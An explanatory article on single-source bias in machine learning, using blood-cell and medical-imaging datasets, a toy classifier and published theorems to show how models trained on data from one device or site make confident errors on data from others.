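# Single-source bias in training data and confident errors on data from other sources

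## What single-source bias is

Single-source bias is the tendency of a machine-learning model to treat regularities in its one training source as true of all data. A dataset collected with one device, at one site, and through one processing pipeline has properties specific to it, such as a noise texture, a colour balance, or a habitual way of framing the object. A model trained only on that dataset has no examples in which those properties differ. It can then give wrong answers on data from another device, and can assign those answers a high probability.

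Blood cell counting is a convenient first example. Laboratories diagnose many diseases by counting the types of white cell on a stained slide, and engineers have long tried to automate the count. In *A dataset of microscopic peripheral blood cell images* (2020), Acevedo, Merino and colleagues released 17,092 pictures of single cells from the Hospital Clinic of Barcelona. An automatic machine stained the slides, a CellaVision DM96 analyser photographed the cells, and every picture measures 360 by 363 pixels. The team considered this uniformity a merit, since the staining doesn't depend on who is on duty, and expected the collection to become a canonical benchmark. *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory* reports that other groups have used it to compare classifiers. Now suppose that a clinic elsewhere runs a classifier trained on the Barcelona pictures,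 but uses a different stain and takes its pictures with a smartphone clamped to the eyepiece of an old microscope. Nearly every pixel in its picture of a neutrophil, the most common white cell, will be different, even though the cell is of the same type.

A *source* is the combination of device, site, settings and processing that produced a set of data, so the same analyser with a new stain counts as a new source. A *background regularity* is a property of the data that comes from the source rather than from the thing the model should recognise. The word "background" is slightly misleading because some of these regularities, such as sensor noise, lie over the cell as well as around it.

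A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) gives the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model can appear to find collapsed lungs on X-rays by finding the tubes, but it would then miss patients who have not yet been treated. The tube comes from the treatment and not from the scanner, so a shortcut need not be a background regularity. Some background regularities are also not shortcuts.

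*Out-of-distribution data* are data that follow a different distribution from the training data. Examples include images from a new scanner, images of a new group of patients, and a photograph of a cat. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish between a single odd image, where one can assume the model still works on everything else, and drift in the whole stream of data, which calls for a decision about the model itself. A change of scanner is a form of drift because it alters every image.

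### Constant background and source-label confounding

Researchers who say that a model "learned the scanner" may mean either of two different situations. Let $B$ be the background and $Y$ the label. In the first situation, called a constant background, every training image comes from scanner A. $B$ then has only one value $b$, which provides no information about the label, so $P(Y \mid B=b) = P(Y)$. In the second, called source-label confounding, the sick patients were scanned on scanner A and the healthy ones on scanner B. Then $P(Y \mid B) \neq P(Y)$, and in the extreme case the background determines the label.

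| | Constant background | Source-label confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every image from scanner A | Sick patients from scanner A, healthy ones from scanner B |
| Information about the label in the background | None | Some, up to all of it |
| Is the background a shortcut? | No | Yes |
| What can go wrong on scanner C | Features of the disease come out differently | The same, and the background itself pushes the answer towards one class |

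Under confounding, a model lowers its training error by using the background to predict the label. A constant background doesn't help it do this, but the model can still learn to rely on measurements that work only while the background stays the same, because no training example penalises it for doing so. Adding data from another source can easily introduce confounding. For example, if a team has only scanner-A images of both groups and adds a large batch of images of healthy patients from scanner B, the data becomes more diverse, but the scanner is now correlated with the diagnosis.

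Raabin-WBC, a collection of about 40,000 images of white cells and stain artefacts, contains both situations. Mousavi Kouzehkanan, Saghari and colleagues describe it in *A large dataset of white blood cells containing cell locations and types* (2022). Basophils make up about one per cent of white cells in normal blood, too few to collect from ordinary slides, so the team took all of its basophils from one slide of a patient with chronic myeloid leukaemia. *New segmentation and feature extraction algorithm for classification of white blood cells* (Tavakoli, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2021) reports that the training images of basophils were taken with an LG G3 phone on a Zeiss microscope, and those of the other four cell types with a Samsung Galaxy S5 on an Olympus. The equipment is therefore constant across the four common types, but a model could identify basophils from the effects of the phone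 alone. Several COVID-19 chest X-ray collections have the same flaw on a larger scale.

### Why a held-out test set from the same source misses both

The standard check on a model is to set aside part of the data before training and measure accuracy on that part afterwards. This estimates accuracy on the distribution that supplied the data, $P_{\text{tr}}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the image, but gives no information about accuracy on any other distribution. If the background is constant, the test images have the same background as the training images, so a harmful dependence on it causes no test errors. Confounding is worse, because the shortcut also works on the test images and raises the score.

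Raabin-WBC's first test set, Test-A, is an example. It holds 4,339 images of the same quality as the training images. Its 89 basophils and the 212 in the training set all come from the same leukaemia slide. A network that had learned to recognise the LG phone, the Zeiss microscope or that patient would label all 89 test basophils correctly.

Collecting more images from the same place doesn't remove single-source bias. Goldman and Tsotsos, in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), consider a team that gathers every X-ray a hospital takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, that is a fair random sample, but only of that hospital's X-rays. A bigger sample makes estimates for that hospital more precise without showing whether they hold elsewhere. Goldman and Tsotsos also argue that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation and that evaluators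 should instead examine how a model reaches its decisions. The point about the single hospital doesn't depend on that much stronger conclusion.

A developer needs an *external test*, which uses data from a source that contributed nothing to training. Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology*, trained models on Raabin-WBC and tested them on two other sets. LISC, an older collection, clearly qualifies as external because it has a different camera, microscope and stain. Test-B, the second test set of Raabin-WBC, also differs from most of the training data in camera and microscope, but it is less clearly external. The whole collection used only two phones and two microscopes, so the Test-B cells were presumably photographed with the same LG–Zeiss pair as the training basophils. Test-B contains only lymphocytes and neutrophils, so a network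 that associates the LG–Zeiss background with basophils would be biased towards an answer that is always wrong on this set. An error on Test-B could therefore come from confounding as easily as from a change of camera.

Without an external test, the failure can go unnoticed for a long time. As Castro, Walker and Glocker point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), the images a model receives after deployment have no verified labels, so nobody can directly compute its accuracy on them.

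### What else changes between two hospitals

An external test at another hospital changes much more than the scanner. Castro and colleagues sort the differences with the help of a third quantity, the patient's real anatomy $Z$, which nobody observes directly and of which the image $X$ is an imperfect measurement. The kinds of shift differ in which probability changes between training and use:

- Acquisition shift changes $P(X \mid Z)$. The same anatomy gives a different picture, because the scanner, resolution, contrast or protocol differs. *RadEdit* (2023) adds patient positioning and the markings on the image to the list.
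- Population shift changes $P(Z)$. The patients differ in age, sex, habits or genetics.
- Prevalence shift changes $P(Y)$. The disease is more common in one place than in the other.
- Annotation shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$. Two hospitals would label the same image differently, perhaps because one uses another grading scale or less experienced readers.

There is a fifth kind, manifestation shift, in which the disease alters the anatomy differently in the two groups. Single-source bias appears under acquisition shift, which seldom occurs alone. Castro and colleagues describe a hypothetical tumour model trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of older patients, which a hospital then runs on ordinary 1.5-tesla scans. The image quality changes, but so do the patients' ages, and with them the size of the brain and the mix of tumours. If accuracy falls, the hospital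 can't tell from the size of the fall which change was responsible.

Real comparisons also involve several differences at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) lists both technology and population shifts between CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, two widely used chest X-ray collections. It also compares skin-disease data from clinics in the United States with data from clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where the population, disease prevalence, season and cameras all differ.

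*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) groups differences in scanners, protocols and patient populations under "covariate shift", which means that $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed. That assumption can be reasonable for a change of patients, but it is doubtful for a change of scanner, at least where the label comes from something other than the image, such as a biopsy. By Bayes' rule, $P(Z \mid X)$ is proportional to $P(X \mid Z)\,P(Z)$, where $Z$ is the underlying anatomy. A new scanner changes $P(X \mid Z)$, so the same pixels can become evidence for different anatomy. For example, eosinophils have orange-red granules and basophils have purple-black ones, so a given reddish purple could indicate one cell type through one camera and the other through a camera with a bluer cast. Even unlimited training data from the first camera would then not produce the best rule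 for the second.

A new scanner's images may also look so different that no training image resembles them. $P(Y \mid X)$ might then be stable in principle, but the model has had no data from which to learn it for such images.

### Capture bias, the older idea

Torralba and Efros described part of this problem in computer vision in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They invited readers to play "Name That Dataset", in which players match sets of three images to the twelve well-known collections they came from, and then trained a simple classifier to play the same game. Since the collections all supposedly sampled the same visual world, a player who does better than chance has picked up on something peculiar to each collection. Torralba and Efros named four causes: selection bias in which scenes are included, label bias in what people call them, negative set bias in the examples of what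 the object is not, and capture bias, which they attributed mostly to photographers' tendency to take pictures of a given object in similar ways.

In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) widened capture bias to include the device as well as viewpoint and lighting, which brings it close to the background regularities described above. They also roughly equated it with covariate shift, which raises the difficulty with Bayes' rule. Liu and He later repeated the game with modern networks and far larger collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024). *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes how others have since applied it in specialised fields, including licence plates and brain scans.

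Single-source bias is a property of a model, unlike capture bias, which is a property of a dataset. A dataset's images can be easy to recognize as its own, and a model trained on them can still work well on images from other cameras. Tommasi and colleagues make the related point that success at telling which dataset an image came from gives little insight into how a model trained on one dataset will perform on another.

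### Measuring accuracy and confidence

Two measures of accuracy come up often. The first, the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), applies to models that give each case a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but many healthy patients might now cross the alarm threshold.

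The *F1 score* does depend on a threshold. With $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1 = 2\times\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}+\text{sensitivity}}.$$

F1 depends on prevalence, the share of patients who are sick, which makes it hard to compare across hospitals. A model that catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy has an F1 of 0.90 on 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. On 100 sick and 1,000 healthy patients, the same model with the same scanner has an F1 of 0.62. Accuracy also generally depends on prevalence, and *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) counts both among the most common measures in comparisons of medical image classifiers.

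*Confidence* is the probability that a model assigns to the answer it gives. *Calibration* is the agreement between that probability and the actual share of correct answers: of all the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80%, about 80% are right. To put a number on it, researchers sort predictions into groups of similar confidence and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The result is the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

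$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and if those are all its predictions, the ECE is 0.35 as well. Add 100 predictions at 70% confidence, of which 70 are right, and the ECE falls to 0.175, although the first hundred patients are no better off. Because of the absolute value, the ECE also doesn't distinguish a model that is too sure of itself from one that is too timid.

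### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on single-source bias. Mathematical analysis can show that a model will learn a fixed background under stated assumptions, but not how large the effect is in a working hospital. Estimating the effect of acquisition alone requires experiments that change only the device or the processing and keep the objects and labels the same. Tests at other hospitals measure the loss of accuracy that patients would face, but they combine the effects of all the shifts. Audits of datasets establish whether the source is recognisable from the data. If it is, a model could use it as a shortcut, but the audit doesn't prove that a given model does. Measurements of confidence show whether users could have told from the model's own probabilities that it was likely to be wrong. Work outside medicine helps separate what is peculiar to medical images from what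 follows from learning on one source. Attempts at repair come closest to testing the cause, because if adding sources or removing the source signal restores the lost accuracy, the source probably caused at least part of the loss.

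## Why training builds a fixed background into a model

A model can learn to respond to a constant background even though doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. Some of a model's weights can take different values without changing its accuracy on the training data, so the training procedure determines which values they end up with.

### A toy model

A classifier with three terms is enough to show the effect. It is only an illustration and doesn't describe any real system:

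$$\text{logit} = \text{evidence} + w\,b + c, \qquad P(\text{disease}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{logit}}}.$$

The evidence comes from the patient's anatomy and equals 4 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. The background $b$ could be the overall brightness of a scanner's images. Training sets the weight $w$ and the offset $c$. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 to 88%, and a logit of −2 to 12%.

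Suppose half the training patients are sick and every image comes from a scanner with $b=1$. The logits are then $4+(w+c)$ for the sick and $w+c$ for the healthy, so only the sum $w+c$ affects the predictions. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the two logits are equally far on either side of zero. This requires $w+c=-2$, and the model then classifies every patient correctly with 88% confidence.

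Gradient descent determines how −2 is divided between $w$ and $c$, which the data leave open. For a patient with label $y$ (1 if sick, 0 if healthy) and predicted probability $p$, the slope of the loss is $(p-y)\,b$ with respect to $w$ and $p-y$ with respect to $c$. These are equal because $b=1$. If both weights start at zero, they change by the same amount at every step and finish at $w=c=-1$, so the background contributes half of the −2.

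On a new scanner with $b=5$, a sick patient gets a logit of $4-5-1=-2$. The model puts the probability of disease at 12%, so it is 88% confident of the wrong answer. Other ways of dividing the −2 give the same predictions on the old scanner and quite different ones on the new one:

| $w$ | $c$ | P(disease), sick patient, $b=1$ | P(disease), sick patient, $b=5$ | P(disease), healthy patient, $b=5$ |
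|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| −1 | −1 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | −3 | 88% | 99.8% | 88% |

The model in the middle row classifies everyone on the new scanner as healthy, and the one in the bottom row classifies everyone as sick. Both still have an AUC of 1 there, because every sick patient scores higher than every healthy one.

Because $w$ and $c$ always move together, the difference between them never changes during training. So a model that starts at $w=1$, $c=-1$ ends in the harmless top row, and one that starts at $w=2$, $c=-2$ ends in the bottom row. The errors can also become more confident than they do in this toy model. If training could also adjust the weight on the evidence, all the weights would keep growing as long as training continued, and the confidence in the wrong answer would approach 100%.

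Some ordinary precautions would prevent this problem in the toy model. If an engineer subtracted the average brightness from every image, $b$ would be 0 throughout training and $w$ would stay at its starting value, which is harmless if close to zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would push $w$ to zero if it applied only to $w$, but if it applied equally to $w$ and $c$, it would favour an even split between them, which is the harmful solution. The toy model therefore shows that training can build in a fixed background, but not that it must do so in a real network.

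### Feature contamination

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, proved that a small neural network picks up a background of this kind even when it has no need of an offset. Their data consist of many features, each a direction $m_j$ in the space of possible images, all of length one and perpendicular to each other. Some are *core features*, which predict the label everywhere. The others are *background features*. An image with label $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, both equally likely, is the sum

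$$x=\sum_{j\in\text{core}} y\,z_j\,m_j+\sum_{j\in\text{background}} z_j\,m_j .$$

Each strength $z_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the label and of the other strengths. The label changes the sign of the core part of the image but not of the background part. In the blood cell example, the shape of the nucleus would be a core feature and the tint of the slide a background feature. The tint varies a little from slide to slide but stays within the range one laboratory produces. For the out-of-distribution data, Zhang and colleagues keep the core features the same and change the range of the background strengths to −1 to 0.

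The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units, or neurons:

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\,\text{ReLU}(\langle w_k,x\rangle),\qquad \text{ReLU}(u)=\max(u,0).$$

Neuron $k$ computes a weighted sum of the image, $\langle w_k,x\rangle$, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output weight $a_k$ is fixed at $+1/m$ or $-1/m$, and the sign of the network's output $h(x)$ gives the predicted label. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights $w_k$ after each random batch of images to minimise the hinge loss $\max(1-y\,h(x),0)$. This loss is zero when $h(x)$ has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

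The mechanism depends on when a neuron learns. An image changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on that image. The change is proportional to $a_k\,y\,x$, so a neuron with a positive output weight adds images of one class to its weights and subtracts images of the other. Both classes have the same background on average. If the neuron were active on both classes equally often, the background would cancel. But neurons start with random weights, so each responds slightly more to one class than to the other, and SGD enlarges the difference until many neurons are active on one class only. Such a neuron keeps adding images, background included, and almost never subtracts any. Its push towards background feature $m_j$ is proportional to

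$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbf 1_{\text{own class}}-\mathbf 1_{\text{other class}})\;\mathbf 1_{\text{active}}\;z_j\right],$$

where each $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is positive whenever the neuron is active mostly on its own class.

Consider a single neuron with one core and one background feature, both at full strength, so that a sick patient's image is $(1,1)$ and a healthy patient's is $(-1,1)$. For simplicity, suppose the output weight is +1 and each update adds or subtracts a tenth of the image.

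1. The neuron starts with weights $(0.1,\,0)$. Its weighted sum is 0.1 for the sick patient and −0.1 for the healthy one, so only the sick patient's image changes the weights.
2. The weights become $(0.2,\,0.1)$. The healthy patient's sum is $-0.2+0.1=-0.1$, so the neuron is still silent on that image, and it stays silent at every later step.
3. After five updates the weights are $(0.6,\,0.5)$. The output for the sick patient is 1.1, the loss is zero, and learning stops. The background has nearly as much weight as the core feature.

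A linear neuron, which has no ReLU, would also respond to the healthy patient's image, and training would subtract that image from the weights. Each pair of images would then change the weights by $(0.1,0.1)-(-0.1,0.1)=(0.2,0)$, and the background weight would stay at zero.

Zhang and colleagues state this precisely for large networks in four theorems, each of which holds with high probability over the random initialization. In their notation, $\Theta(1)$ denotes a quantity that stays between two positive constants as the number of features $d_0$ grows, $o(1)$ denotes one that shrinks to zero, $O(\cdot)$ denotes an upper bound up to a constant factor, and a tilde means "up to logarithmic factors".

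- Theorem 4.1: after enough training, a constant fraction of the neurons are active almost always on their own class $y$ and almost never on the other, with $\Pr[\text{active}\mid y]=1-O(d_0^{-1/2})$ and $\Pr[\text{active}\mid -y]=o(1)$.
- Theorem 4.2: a constant fraction of the neurons acquire both kinds of feature. With $\mu_j$ for the average of $z_j$ in training, $\sum_{\text{core}}\mu_j\langle w_k,m_j\rangle=y\cdot\Theta(1)$ and $\sum_{\text{background}}\mu_j\langle w_k,m_j\rangle=\tilde\Theta(1)$.
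- Theorem 4.3: the expected loss on training-type data is near zero, $R_{\text{train}}\le o(1)$, while the expected loss on shifted data is of constant order, $R_{\text{OOD}}=\tilde\Theta(1)$.
- Theorem 4.4: if every ReLU is replaced by a linear function, the background weights remain negligible, with $|\langle w_k,m_j\rangle|\le\tilde O(1/\sqrt d)$ for every neuron and every background feature, where $d$ is the dimension of the input.

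Theorem 4.3 doesn't show that the network gives a wrong answer, because a correct answer can still have a hinge loss of constant order. When the background in the example changes from 1 to −1, the output for the sick patient falls from 1.1 to $0.6-0.5=0.1$, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.9. A mirror-image neuron for healthy patients, with weights $(-0.6,\,0.5)$ and output weight −1, weakens in the same way. The two-neuron network still classifies both patients correctly but with low confidence, which is a milder failure than the toy model's confident errors.

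This mechanism produces confident errors only if the background contaminates the two classes' neurons unequally. Suppose the healthy patients' neuron had started at $(-0.9,\,0)$. It would have ended at $(-1.0,\,0.1)$ after only one update, with the training outputs still 1.1 and −1.1. Now let a new device raise the background to 7. For a healthy patient, the sick patients' neuron gives $-0.6+3.5=2.9$ and the healthy patients' neuron gives $1.0+0.7=1.7$. The network's output is +1.2, so it classifies the patient as sick by a wider margin than for any correct answer in training. The theorems don't cover this case, but it requires only an uneven start and a large enough shift.

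### Why the linear toy model fails anyway

The toy model is linear, and Theorem 4.4 seems to exempt linear models, but the toy model differs in requiring an offset. Its evidence is 4 or 0, so the dividing line between the classes has to be at 2, and a constant background can help put it there. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the core features are symmetric around zero and the classes are equally common, so the best dividing line is already at zero.

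Changing the toy's evidence to +2 and −2 removes the failure. With both weights at zero, the sick patient pushes $w$ up by 0.12 and the healthy patient pushes it down by 0.12, so $w$ stays at zero. These updates cancel only when the classes are equal in size. If only one patient in ten is sick, the best value of $w+c$ is about −1.28, and gradient descent from zero gives $w=c=-0.64$. At $b=5$ a sick patient's logit is then $2-3.20-0.64=-1.84$, and the model is 86% confident that the patient is healthy. Classes of equal size are rare in medicine, so Theorem 4.4 offers real linear classifiers little protection.

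*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) has a related result for ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights. In its two-feature model, shrinking the feature associated with the environment always reduces the error in a new setting if that feature was correlated with the label in training and no longer is. The analysis requires the training correlation. This is consistent with the earlier point that a linear model that needs no offset gains little from using the background unless the background predicts the label. A ReLU network can pick up the background even when it needs no offset and the background does not predict the label.

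Real networks can also behave almost linearly. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes earlier work proving that ReLU networks approach linear functions along any straight line leading away from the origin, so a large enough change of background can put a real network in the same situation as the toy model.

### How far the theorems reach

The assumption that features are perpendicular is the least worrying one. Zhang and colleagues made it to keep the problem easy, so that the network couldn't learn the background merely because it overlapped with the core features. They state that the results extend to overlapping features.

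They checked several other assumptions by simulation, with 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 neurons. In one set of runs, they let both layers learn, added offsets, replaced plain SGD with the AdamW optimiser, and made the label depend non-linearly on the core features. The background weights grew with ReLU and with three other activation functions (GELU, sigmoid and tanh), and the loss on shifted data was large each time. The same happened even when they trained a network directly on the core features by having it output their strengths.

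The evidence for deeper networks is thinner. Zhang and colleagues added a brick-red border to every picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a 32-layer network on them. The border is the same for every class, so it is very close to a constant background. When they visualised what a late layer responded to, the colours differed visibly from those of a network trained on the original pictures. That suggests the border had become part of the learned features. But they compared visualisations rather than accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how many answers would change if the border were blue.

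In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal features of CLIP, a large image model trained on varied data. The new networks had the same design as CLIP and were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The researchers then fitted a simple linear classifier to each set of features. In one pair, CLIP scored 70.4% on ImageNet and the copy scored 69.9%, but on five test sets with other kinds of pictures, CLIP averaged 39.4% and the copy 31.6%. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the gap, because a copy should inherit whatever correlations the teacher has. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that contamination is the cause either. The copy was trained to match CLIP only on ImageNet pictures, and many different networks could do that and still produce different features on other pictures.

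The assumption that matters most for scanners is that the background reverses sign. Brightness can plausibly move from above some midpoint to below it, but sensor noise can't become negative, though it can weaken or disappear. If the background in the one-neuron example disappears, the output for the sick patient falls from 1.1 to 0.6, a much smaller drop than a reversal causes. The analysis also explains little about artefacts that never occurred in training. SGD only moves weights along directions present in the training images, so in this model the network would barely react to a new, perpendicular pattern. Real networks do react to unfamiliar noise, so another mechanism must be involved.

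The push towards a background feature is also roughly proportional to the feature's average strength. Subtracting the training average from each pixel would therefore remove most of the push at the first layer, as it does in the toy model. This wouldn't be enough in a deep network, because the later layers receive the outputs of ReLUs, which are never negative and so have positive averages.

Theoretical work also suggests that making a network deeper doesn't solve the problem. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) analysed ReLU networks on artificial tasks in which the right response depends on context. They found that such networks tend to learn mixed internal features rather than cleanly separated ones, and that more hidden layers strengthen this tendency. They didn't study backgrounds, so their result supports contamination only by analogy.

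### Underspecification

The toy model has a line of solutions that fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same score on held-out data from the training distribution. Because the procedure selects models only by that score, it may return one that fails outside that distribution even when a sound one was available.

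Of the tests D'Amour and colleagues ran, the one on retinal photographs is the closest to a change of device. They took a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and trained its final stage ten times on images from the United States and India. The ten models differed only in the random starting weights of that stage. The training images came from four types of camera, and the team then tested the models on images from a fifth.

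The models' AUCs varied more on the new camera (287 images) than on the standard test set (3,712 images). Smaller test sets give noisier estimates, but size alone is unlikely to explain the difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. Both would have passed the same checks before deployment, but the same stated probability from each would have meant different things at a clinic with the new camera.

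The test used only one new camera and fewer than 300 images, and it measures disagreement between models more than average loss of accuracy. The training data came from four cameras, so this is not single-source bias in the strict sense. If anything, that makes the result more troubling, because four cameras were not enough to determine how the models would behave on images from a fifth.

The effect is easier to see with artificial changes to ordinary photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. On the normal test set, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the normal test set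 barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated one.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) treats the problem as one of identifiability, meaning whether the data could in principle single out the right model. Its experiments use the same network and the same inputs but vary how the inputs are described mathematically. The reasoning is that when training data covers only a limited range, the engineer has to supply what the data can't through choices like this one.

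Underspecification and feature contamination overlap, but they predict different patterns of failure. D'Amour and colleagues diagnose underspecification from the spread between models that differ only in their random seed. That test could miss contamination, because Theorem 4.2 holds for nearly every random start. Retrained networks should therefore share the same dependence on the background, much as toy models that start close to zero all finish close to $w=-1$. Ten retrained models that agree on data from a new camera may all be wrong in the same way.

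### Spurious correlation and simplicity bias

The usual explanation for failures on new data is the shortcut, or spurious correlation, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives an image's background as a standard example. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the picture, so the most accurate model on that dataset has to use them. But when the background is constant, a model that ignores it can score as well as any other.

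*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formally defines spurious correlation. Each example has a class label $y$ and a second label $b$ that generates the spurious features. The two labels are dependent in training, $P(y,b)\neq P(y)P(b)$, and independent at test time. A constant background doesn't fit this definition, because a $b$ that never varies is independent of $y$ in training. Methods that work by breaking spurious correlations therefore don't address it.

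*Simplicity bias* is another common explanation. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) defines it as the tendency of networks to learn only the simplest features and neglect useful but more complex ones. There is good evidence for it, at least in small networks. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, on one synthetic dataset, a network trained by gradient descent relies only on the one feature that a straight line can separate. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the proof to data that no straight line can separate. It also raises the possibility that training to a very small loss strengthens the bias.

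A recent proof shows how strong this effect can be in the XOR problem, where the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input is useful alone. Earlier work established how many examples a two-layer ReLU network needs to learn this rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows that this many examples are no longer enough when the data also contain a simple cue correlated with the label.

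All these results concern cues that predict the label. A constant background doesn't, so simplicity bias can't explain why a network would learn the background, but it can explain why a network might rely on a core feature that works on only one device. On slides from one laboratory, raw colour separates eosinophils from basophils and is simpler to learn than the shape of the nucleus or the texture of the granules. A network biased towards simple features would tend to rely on colour, the cue that a new stain or camera changes most. This failure can occur without contamination or a spurious correlation, because the colour of the granules is a real property of the cells.

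### A theorem that seems to show the opposite

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) claim to prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a model trained on a single domain, meaning one kind of image such as X-rays or satellite pictures, discards the features that identify that domain. Their theorem is that $I(x_d;z)=0$, where $x_d$ is those features, $z$ is the model's internal representation, and the *mutual information* $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If single-domain training really removed the background from the representation, changing the background should do no harm.

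A quantity that never varies has zero mutual information with everything, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model ignores a fixed background. In the toy model, $b$ is always 1 during training, so $I(b;\text{logit})=0$, but $w=-1$ and the predictions collapse when $b$ becomes 5.

Zhang and colleagues' result conflicts with Yang and colleagues' only when the background varies within the source, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' data. In that case, the two results describe different procedures. Yang and colleagues assume an ideal learner that compresses its input as far as the task allows, and they accept that full compression may not occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues follow SGD step by step.

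Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the collapse is far from complete. They trained networks on 11 single-domain datasets and measured how well detectors could recognise foreign images, such as handwritten digits shown to a network trained on slides of colon tissue. To catch 95% of the foreign images, a detector based on that network's confidence also had to flag 53% of the ordinary colon images, but a detector based on distances between the same network's internal features had to flag only 12.5%. For a network trained on kidney tissue, the figures were 76.6% and 3.8%. The internal features must therefore have kept a good deal of information about the domain that the confidence scores hardly reflected.

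## Experiments that change only the device or the processing

Researchers measure the effect of a real scanner by recording the same object on several devices and running one model on all the recordings. In Castro and colleagues' terms, only $P(X \mid Z)$ changes between devices. If the model detects a mutation in one recording of a tumour but not in another, at least one answer is wrong, and the tumour can't be the reason they differ.

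Pathology suits this design because the same glass slide can go through any number of scanners. Brain researchers have to send volunteers from one MRI machine to the next, in what they call a travelling-heads study. A person never lies in exactly the same position twice, and even one machine gives slightly different images on repeat scans. A good study therefore also repeats some scans on the same machine to measure how much the images vary without a change of device.

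Many studies have no paired recordings and instead compare different patients, matched at best for age and sex. Their evidence is weaker because the groups may differ in other ways.

### Lung tumours on six scanners

In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues digitised each of 323 lung tumour specimens on six commercial slide scanners from five makers. The task was to predict from the image whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which laboratory tests had already established for every specimen.

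A digitised slide is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into patches. A *foundation model* then turns each patch into a list of numbers. This is a large model pretrained on broad data, and its internal features are reused for many tasks. A small classifier averages the lists and outputs a logit for the mutation. Carloni and colleagues trained only the small parts that follow the foundation model, on 1,144 slides from two public collections.

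They measured disagreement between scanners with the coefficient of variation (CoV). If $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits that specimen $m$ receives on the different scanners, then over $M$ specimens

$$\text{CoV}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\sigma_m}{|\mu_m|}.$$

A model unaffected by the scanner would score 0. The table gives results on 224 test specimens for five foundation models, with and without a remedy called ScanGen.

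| Foundation model | AUC | CoV | AUC with ScanGen | CoV with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 | 0.768 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 | 0.744 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 | 0.758 | 0.206 |
| Gigapath | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.770 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 | 0.835 | 0.215 |

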